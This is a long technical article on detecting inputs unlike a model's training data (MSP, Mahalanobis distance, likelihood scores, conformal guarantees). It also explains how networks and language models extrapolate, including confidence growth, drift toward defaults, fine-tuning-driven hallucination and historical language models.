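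A more practical weakness is that G assesses the response without the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer would be terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower, but G would assign it the same probability. Likewise, "No more than 500" could be the limit on a deduction or a dose of paracetamol in milligrams. The researchers suggest training L to repeat the subject in its response, so that the word "shower" would appear there and G would assign it a low probability. That should help with short answers, but the check would then depend on L following its training, which the formal guarantee doesn't cover.

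## Can a model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Emde and colleagues' certified system works only if its small model gives off-topic text a low probability. Many other safeguards depend on a similar assumption, that something measurable about a network changes when it receives an unfamiliar input. If that assumption holds, a company could make an assistant more predictable by giving a fixed reply to any request that a detector flags, or by passing the request to a person. The company wouldn't need to know what the assistant would have said.

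Most research on OOD detection uses image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The same methods, with small changes, work on language models.

### Three ways to score an input

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by developers. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Suppose two familiar tax questions score 0.2 and 0.5, and two unfamiliar off-topic questions score 0.4 and 0.9. The off-topic question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

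The simplest score is the model's confidence in its own answer. A classifier computes a number z(k) for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k|x) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all classes j

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability the model assigns to any class. If three classes get scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts these to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the MSP is 67%. Developers can treat a low MSP as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. They can also have the model abstain when its confidence is low, but that is a different use, since a model can be unsure about an ordinary question.

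MSP fails because the classifier has to divide all the probability among the classes it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labeled many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labeled real trucks. The opposite error occurs when a photograph contains objects from several training classes. More than one label is right, so confidence drops even though the photograph resembles the training data. MSP distinguished such photographs from photographs of new objects with an AUROC of only about 60%.

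They found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96.3% accuracy. They set a threshold on BART's confidence so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed. Of the pairs from a collection based on image captions, 95% to 96% also passed, so the threshold was no better than guessing at telling them apart from familiar pairs. Of the pairs from a question-answering collection, 83% to 88% passed. The caption result is weak evidence of failure, because those pairs come with the same task and the same three possible answers, so BART may have handled them well. The question-answering pairs come from a different task, and BART was still confident enough for most of them to pass.

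A second score measures distance. It uses a classifier's features, its activations just before the final step. Researchers calculate the features' average μ(c) for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how far they normally spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of an input with features f(x) is then:

D(x) = the minimum, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))

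Dividing by the normal spread makes a deviation count for less in features that normally vary more. If two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance in the first but only 0.09 in the second. The method flags an input when its distance from every class is large.

This score fails when the network has no feature that separates the new input from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks. The task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the features it computed for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the AUROC for detecting dogs was 53.7%. Even when useful features exist, many irrelevant ones can obscure them. Restricting the detector to the most helpful features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find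 those features. The features that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

The first two scores depend on what a classifier learned in order to choose among its classes. The third avoids this by training a model to estimate how probable an input is. For a text with tokens x(1) to x(T), a language model computes:

p(x) = p(x(1)) · p(x(2)|x(1)) · … · p(x(T)|x(1), …, x(T−1))

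The seemingly most direct method flags an input when the model assigns it a low probability, or likelihood. This can fail because unfamiliar inputs sometimes get a higher likelihood than the training data. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, explain this by the difference between the most probable inputs and the typical ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because vastly more sequences have about 60. A detector that looked for low likelihood would not flag the all-heads sequence, even though it is atypical.

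Li and colleagues add that likelihood is only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are:

P(OOD|x) / P(familiar|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|familiar)] × [P(OOD) / P(familiar)]

A model of the familiar data estimates only p(x|familiar), the probability of an input given that it is familiar. Suppose a detector uses such a model to spot animals other than cats and dogs. If the training data has as many dog pictures as cat pictures, but the dogs span 1,000 breeds and the cats span only 10, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A likelihood score could therefore make ordinary dogs look unfamiliar.

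A better model of the familiar data can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In another of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, with the same spread of 1. Scoring by likelihood under the true distribution of familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centered far below 0 gives about 92%, because it treats larger numbers as less likely and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger. But developers could choose that model only if they already knew where the unfamiliar inputs were.

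### Detectors find what their designers expected

A score that works for one kind of unfamiliar input may not work for another. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested many scores on their five kinds of unexpected image. The table gives AUROC for several of these scores on a vision transformer, a type of network now common for images. Attacks are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier.

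| Score | New objects | Attacks | Computer-generated images | Blur, snow and similar damage | Two known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91% | 58% | 65% | 79% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 97% | 75% | 69% | 83% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89% | 86% | 72% | 96% | 26% |
| Combination of several scores | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 73% |

All four scores did well on new objects, the kind of input researchers usually test. Measuring distance in every layer helped greatly with damaged images, but photographs with two known objects scored as more normal than ordinary ones, so its AUROC on them was far below 50%. The combination had the best average, 84% against 78% for the best single score. On an older type of network, it only tied with the best single score.

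A company therefore can't take a detector's result on one benchmark as evidence that it will notice whatever customers send.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the tax assistant's requests are out of scope, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests:

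- 100 are out of scope, and the detector catches 95;
- 9,900 are in scope, and the detector wrongly flags 495.

The detector raises 590 alarms, of which 95 (about 16%) are correct. If 20% of requests were out of scope, about 83% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when only 1% of requests are out of scope, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

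AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of input is. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 99%. Researchers would call that excellent, even though five of every six alarms in the example concern ordinary customers.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm and how much harm a missed request could do. Refusing 495 legitimate requests to stop 95 out-of-scope ones is hard to justify if most of the 95 ask for poems. The false alarms are much easier to accept if an alarm only triggers a slower check, or if a missed request could lead to a child being poisoned. Only 5 of the 9,410 requests that the detector lets through are out of scope, so the company can be fairly confident about those.

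Many detectors are much worse than this one. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 14 image classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, again with a 5% false alarm rate. On average, MSP missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. If 1% of a classifier's inputs were unfamiliar, only about 6% of such a detector's alarms would be for unfamiliar inputs.

### Early evidence that broad pretraining helps

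Narrow training does little to make a classifier learn features that distinguish its subject from everything else, so broader training might make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) provided early evidence for this. It compared classifiers trained from scratch on a small collection of photographs with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the small one. It used maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect eight kinds of unfamiliar image, none of which came from the pretraining data.

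Average AUROC rose on all three small collections. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes such as cats and trucks, it rose from 91.5% to 94.5%, with gains on all eight kinds. Once the results are split up, the averages are less convincing for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger ones.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100: from scratch | CIFAR-100: pretrained | Tiny ImageNet: from scratch | Tiny ImageNet: pretrained |
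|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.8% | 96.5% | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Two-valued noise | 52.3% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Blobs | 85.9% | 89.6% | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| Textures | 73.5% | 79.7% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| House numbers | 74.5% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 70.5% | 70.9% | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| Other object classes | 75.5% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
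| Average | 69.4% | 83.1% | 71.8% | 73.9% |

About 86% of pretraining's gain on CIFAR-100 came from the two kinds of random noise. Excluding them, the average gain was under 3 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection worse for four of the eight kinds of input, and excluding Gaussian noise, there was no average gain. Pretraining barely helped, or slightly hurt, with scenes and other object classes, which are closer than noise to what a deployed system would receive.

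Two years later, a larger pretrained network did much better on the hard cases. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They then used Mahalanobis distance to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a near-OOD task because the two collections look alike. This raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96%. On a genome-sequence task, pretraining without labels raised the best result from 66% to 77%.

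The researchers scored about 96% on the image task themselves, so the network roughly matched them. But the improvement didn't come from broad data alone. An older kind of network pretrained on the same 21,000 categories scored only 82%, below the previous record, and a larger version scored 90%.

Showing the detector a few unfamiliar examples improved its performance further. With one example image from each unfamiliar class, AUROC on the image task rose to 98.7%. On the genome task, ten examples per class raised it to 86%. A company can similarly use off-topic requests it has already received, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of requests. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other," it correctly labeled bottles and cans as other but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

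### What larger models have changed

By 2026, detectors could get similar results from a pretrained network without fine-tuning it. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on images without labels, and gave their detector only unlabeled CIFAR-100 images. It reached an AUROC of 94.3% at distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. That is slightly below the 96% from 2021, so methods for this task have become more convenient but not more accurate.

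Their detector is a small additional network with about 8 million parameters, which trains in two minutes. It learns how the familiar inputs' features are distributed and measures two things at any point z: the slope s(z) of the log-probability, and its curvature κ(z). The score is based on their ratio:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

This corrects the error that a plain likelihood score makes with 100 heads. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the ratio for a point z is ‖z‖²/d. Typical points lie about √d from the center, so their ratio is about 1. At the center, where the probability density is highest, the ratio is 0, and the detector can flag the point as untypical. This result depends on which quantity the detector measures. Li and colleagues point out that if it checked the average of the coordinates instead of the distance, the center would look perfectly typical.

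Barkley and colleagues compared this detector with a version of Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels, using 59 combinations of models and tasks. As the DINOv3 and Qwen3 models got larger, both detectors improved and the gap between them almost disappeared. With weaker models, which detector did better depended on the task. The Qwen3 models are language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't limited to images. On the largest of these, the new detector added only 5.4 milliseconds per request, which makes it practical to check every request before the model starts writing.

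Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale. They compared 54 image models, spanning nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, using MSP on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. AUROC rose fairly steadily with accuracy until models classified about 75% of ordinary images correctly. Above that, equally accurate models differed considerably in how well they detected new objects, and the pretraining data mattered more.

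Some of the best detectors in this comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the same collection, so these models had already learned about the objects they were supposed to flag as unfamiliar. This also complicates the 2021 result, because Fort and colleagues used the same pretraining collection, which includes many animals and vehicles. Broad pretraining may help partly because it leaves fewer things unfamiliar to the model.

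To find out how much better detection could get, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD. A more flexible classifier might do better, because this one could draw only straight boundaries between the two groups, so calling the shortfall irreducible, as they do, is too strong. The gap between this classifier and the best real detector is more worrying, and it remained large as models grew.

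*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a different weakness in the same model family. In that study, large general models beat those pretrained on ImageNet by a wide margin, but DINOv2 did poorly on certain categories, possibly because they were rare in its pretraining data. A broad dataset can still have few examples of some categories, and an average score over many categories won't show which ones.

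### When pretraining has made the unfamiliar familiar

A company that builds a classifier on a general model wants the classifier to flag inputs outside its task, but the general model's pretraining data may include many such inputs. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case by freezing networks pretrained on ImageNet and training only a final layer to classify CIFAR images. For the out-of-scope inputs, they used new ImageNet photographs of objects outside the CIFAR classes.

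The results depended heavily on how the networks had been pretrained. When the task was classifying CIFAR-100 images, MSP reached an AUROC of 80% with a network pretrained on labeled images, but 49%, no better than guessing, with MoCo v2, which was pretrained without labels. Yet the two networks classified ordinary CIFAR-100 images almost equally well, with accuracies of 74% and 72%. MSP also did badly with CLIP, a larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its AUROC was 68%, compared with 93% for a network of the same design pretrained on labeled images.

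Miyai and colleagues suggest that learning from labels packs each class into a tight cluster, so that photographs of bridges, for example, stay together and away from the classes in the task. Learning without labels spreads these photographs out, and some end up in regions that the final layer assigns to one of the task's classes. This would also explain why the models pretrained on labeled ImageNet-21K did so well on ImageNet-OOD. The same spread helps a model learn new tasks, so a property that makes a model adaptable may also make its confidence less trustworthy.

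The networks still contained most of the missing information. The researchers ignored the final layer and measured the distance from an input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, for a fixed k. When the task was CIFAR-100, AUROC for MoCo v2 rose from 49% to 100%.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged, so a detector could separate them from sharp ImageNet photographs without recognizing any objects. Barkley and colleagues shrank all their images to the same low resolution to avoid this. But the method also helped sort ordinary photographs in the Caltech-101 collection, raising AUROC for MoCo v2 from 85% to 96%.

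General language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. A more useful test for them is whether a request is unlike the data for the assistant's job, and one detector uses the general model's breadth to find out. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on text from the job and compare the two:

score(x) = log p(x | general model) − log p(x | fine-tuned model)

Fine-tuning on tax should make a tax question much more probable but a question about doses hardly more probable, so the dose question gets a higher score. The general model provides a rough estimate of how probable the request would be outside the job, which addresses the objection that likelihood is only half of what a detector needs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes the method's effectiveness to the general model's extensive prior knowledge. Emde and colleagues' certified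 check similarly compares a broad model with a narrow one, but it scores the response rather than the request.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested the method on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When posts from online discussion groups were in scope and texts such as film reviews were not, AUROC was above 99% every time. The method was much less reliable when both groups came from the same source and differed only in subject or purpose, with AUROC ranging from 73% to 98%, and the larger model was often no better. On CLINC150, a collection of assistant requests covering 150 purposes, AUROC was 87% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger.

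Their own method tracks which concepts are active as a text passes through the model's layers. It was better at separating news topics but worse on CLINC150, where it reached 74% and 84%. They suspect that the concepts the method tracks are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow purposes. Some of its mistakes on news came from unclear boundaries between topics, which no detector can resolve. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, the technology articles it let through were mostly about companies' earnings.

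Broad pretraining helps a detector recognize unfamiliar inputs, provided the detector uses the model's internal activity or compares the model with a narrower one instead of relying on the final answer's confidence. But none of these experiments compared a general language model with one pretrained on a single field. The classifier that confused dogs with cats suggests but doesn't prove that a model trained only on tax law would do badly with inputs just outside that field.

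### A false-alarm guarantee for medical models

A warning that an input is out of scope is particularly important for fine-tuned specialist models. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) studied two medical models based on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. On questions outside their fields, EYE-LLaMA mostly made things up, while MentaLLaMA usually connected its answer to mental health.

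Their detector switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time and up to 30, until another language model judges that the answer's meaning has changed. The researchers expected answers about the model's own field to keep their meaning with more neurons switched off, because the model should store that knowledge redundantly. An input's strangeness score, α, is 1 minus the fraction of the layer's neurons that had to be switched off to change the answer's meaning.

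They turn this score into an alarm with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input with a set of familiar ones held back for calibration. With n calibration questions, the new question's p-value is:

p = (number of calibration questions with a score of at least α, plus 1) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is below a chosen threshold ε. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions, and three have strangeness scores at least as high as the new question's. Then p is 4/100, or 0.04, which triggers an alarm at ε = 0.05. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to land at any rank among the 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most ε, however good or bad the strangeness score is.

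The full method repeats this in three layers and doubles the average of the three p-values, which preserves the limit even if the layers' results are related. It performed fairly well on unfamiliar inputs that were still medical. With general medical exam questions, AUROC was 91% for EYE-LLaMA and 96% for MentaLLaMA. With questions about COVID-19, it was 83% and 95%.

The exam questions may have been easier to detect partly because of their format, not only because they were unlike the training data. All of them were multiple-choice, and Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions change more easily in general. The detector is also slow, since one request can require more than a dozen extra answers and a comparison after each.

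The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every out-of-scope request. A 5% limit also doesn't solve the base-rate problem, because it still allows the 495 false alarms in the tax example.

It also assumes that new in-scope questions and the calibration questions are independent draws from the same distribution. EYE-LLaMA's false alarms stayed within the limit at every threshold the researchers tried. MentaLLaMA's exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds, which they attribute to calibration data that didn't represent the training data well. A company would have even less control over what its customers ask. If parliament passed a new tax, many customers would start asking about it, and the detector could flag far more than 5% of these legitimate questions until the company recalibrated it with recent questions.

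## What models do with unfamiliar inputs

If no detector stops an unfamiliar request, the model will respond to it. Narrow training data may not determine that response, but networks may still handle unfamiliar inputs in a few regular ways. If they do, developers could predict much of what a narrow model does outside its field, even when its answers there are wrong.

Some researchers have proved that a common kind of classifier becomes more confident as inputs move away from its training data. This seems to conflict with other researchers' finding that networks drift toward one fixed and usually cautious prediction for such inputs.

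### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its outputs change linearly within each one. The outermost regions extend forever, so if an input moves far enough beyond the training data in a straight line, the outputs keep changing at a constant rate.

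Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. For example, if a network gives one class a score of 4 and another a score of 0, the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. If every number in the input is then tripled, the input stays in the same linear region, and the network adds no constants, the scores triple to 12 and 0. The first class's probability rises to 99.9994%, and the implied chance of error falls from 1 in 56 to 1 in 163,000, although the network has no more evidence than before. Added constants change these figures but matter less as the input grows.

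The proof requires that no two classes' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which is very likely true of any normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem because the scores still grow without limit. Radial basis function networks avoid it by computing their scores from an input's distance to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of those examples, they give every class nearly the same probability.

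The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Amounts on a tax return can grow indefinitely, and a ReLU fraud classifier could assign almost 100% confidence to its prediction for a return with amounts far larger than any in its training data.

Classifiers can still be unjustifiably confident about images, so Hein and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained classifiers to spread their probability evenly over all classes when shown random noise, including noise altered to maximize their confidence. This greatly lowered confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

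### Drifting toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks whose inputs consist of many numbers, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to become more alike. They often approached the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore the input:

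f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) · Σ L(f, y(i)), summed over training examples i = 1 to N

Here y(i) is the correct answer for example i, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The constant depends on the choice of loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is each label's share of the training data. If 60% of the training photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, the classifier's predictions drift toward 60% cat and 40% dog. With squared error, the constant is the average answer, so the age estimates of a network trained on people aged 20, 30 and 70 drift toward 40. Some networks also predict how uncertain their estimate is, and their predictions drift toward the average with a wide margin of error.

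The researchers tested this on seven collections of images and one of Amazon reviews, using three losses and several network designs. The unfamiliar inputs included damaged photographs, sketches of familiar objects and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The main network's predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets that the classifier could distinguish more easily.

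The evidence for text is weaker than this summary suggests. It comes from one dataset, and the researchers kept only the reviews the model had misclassified, to make the inputs less familiar. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself have moved the average prediction toward the constant.

Kang and colleagues also offer an explanation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. The weights respond strongly to patterns common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases determine most of the output. The researchers calculated what the biases would produce with no signal, and the result was close to f*.

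This explanation also suggests that the pattern should fail when an unfamiliar input happens to produce strong signals in the network. The researchers found two such cases. Images of digits altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted toward the constant when the faces were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages as speckled noise was added. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

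A model that drifts toward a constant output on unfamiliar inputs is more predictable, but the constant may be a bad answer. If 95% of the tax returns in a training set are honest, a classifier that falls back on the constant will give a bizarre return a 95% chance of being honest.

Developers can avoid this by choosing a loss for which the best constant output is safe. Kang and colleagues gave a system 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so a system that ignores its input should abstain. They trained networks to predict the points for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. These systems abstained more often as images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, though both kinds earned similar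 scores on familiar images.

### When each result holds

The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues make an input's numbers larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues change what the input looks like but keep its numbers in roughly the usual range.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) expect runaway predictions from networks that estimate a quantity with no upper limit, take only a few numbers as input and lack normalization layers (which keep activations at a standard size). They expect predictions to drift toward a constant prediction in networks with high-dimensional inputs, normalization layers or outputs confined to probabilities.

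Two networks trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3 fit that range almost exactly but failed in different ways outside it. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gave about 27 instead of 36, and the error kept growing. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A test within the training range would have revealed little about how either network would fail. But a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x stayed almost exactly right far outside its data, because that function consists of two straight lines.

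A classifier's probability for the wrong class can approach 100%. The fact that probabilities can't grow without limit, which Rocha and colleagues rightly point out, therefore doesn't protect a classifier from the problem Hein and colleagues found. For a ReLU classifier, it matters more whether its inputs can grow without limit.

Language models are less exposed to that problem, since every prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and most models use normalization. A drift toward some default is more plausible. That could still be harmful, and Rocha and colleagues consider drift toward a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a believable middling answer looks less suspicious than an absurdly large one.

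### How fine-tuning shapes a language model's guesses

A language model's default response to unfamiliar inputs may come mostly from fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that it comes from the fine-tuning questions whose answers the model hadn't learned in pretraining.

When a fine-tuning question concerns something the model knows, training can strengthen a link between question and answer that already exists. When it concerns something unknown, such a link is mostly missing. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The researchers call the result a "blind guess":

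P(unf) = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s(i)), summed over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples i

Here s(i) is the answer or reward that developers attach to example i. The formula resembles the one for f*, but the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They estimated how unfamiliar each trivia question was by asking the base model 12 times and counting its wrong answers. Then they varied the answers attached to the unfamiliar questions and kept the rest of the training the same.

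In one experiment, two models were trained on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and the model spread its guesses evenly on unfamiliar test questions. For the second, half of those training answers were B and half were C, and its guesses shifted toward B and C. Both models still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

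The trivia experiment is more useful to a company that wants its assistant to admit ignorance. The researchers compared three sets of training answers:

- With a correct answer for every question, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that reply instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" replies attached without regard to familiarity, it used the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

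The number of "I don't know" examples therefore mattered less than where the researchers put them. Correct answers can also teach a model to make things up if they contain facts the model has no way of knowing.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was never worse, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, an attempt was worthwhile only if p was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained.

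Longer answers, such as biographies, are harder to correct because they may contain both known and unknown facts. During reinforcement learning, developers often score answers with a second model, called a reward model, but some facts are unfamiliar to it too. If the unfamiliar answers in its training data mostly had high scores, it will give high scores to invented facts. Kang and colleagues therefore built a cautious reward model by training it on answers from the same base model. That model's answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the share of claims in the finished models' answers that were true.

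| Training method | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward model made answers vaguer when the subject was obscure. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on sample answers described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model described a series of short films with puppets, which was closer but still partly wrong. Even with the cautious reward model, more than a third of the facts in the biographies were false.

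These results suggest a risk for narrow pretraining. More of an ordinary fine-tuning set would be unfamiliar to a model pretrained only on tax text, so the same correct answers could teach it to bluff more often. The experiments did not test this, because all the models started from the same pretraining. The test questions also came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions, so the results show only what happens when a model lacks facts within a familiar kind of task. A medical question put to a tax assistant may also be an unfamiliar kind of task.

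### Models that have read only old books

Historical language models come closer to a test of narrow pretraining, because their developers leave out everything written after a certain year. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern counterpart on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

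Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic tests of language and numbers but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 halved the overall gap. The researchers suspect the rest comes partly from errors in the scanned text and partly from the subjects old books cover.

Talkie occasionally handled tasks that were entirely new to it. Given a few example programs in Python, a language created decades after its training data ends, it solved some simple problems. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example, and it did far worse than the twin.

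To see how Talkie responds to later history, the researchers measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events, in bits per byte of text. Each halving of the probability the model gives a description adds one bit to that description's total. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Some of the increase could come from new words and names rather than from the events themselves.

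Some later history had leaked into the training data, despite a filter meant to remove it. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie's answer correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws, but it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. Talkie's answers also included some details of World War II and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from modern documents recorded with the wrong date, or from introductions and footnotes that editors later added to old books.

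Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Fine-tuning on modern example answers could teach the model modern knowledge, so they built every example answer from a historical passage, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the."

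They then tested several historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 onward. In each question, they described an event, asked whether the model knew about it, and requested an explanation and the year if it did. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient standard required only a correct detail, which could be the year.

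| Model | Events before the cutoff: strict | Events before the cutoff: lenient | Later events: strict | Later events: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before fine-tuning | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before fine-tuning | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 fine-tuning examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
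| TypewriterLM, 287,860 fine-tuning examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low figures for later events are stronger evidence that little later information leaked into training for Talkie than for TypewriterLM. Talkie's chat version could explain and date about a third of the events before its cutoff, so it would probably have shown more knowledge of later events if much had leaked in. TypewriterLM could rarely do this even for events its training data might have covered. The comparison of Talkie before and after fine-tuning also suggests that a model can store knowledge that a test fails to bring out.

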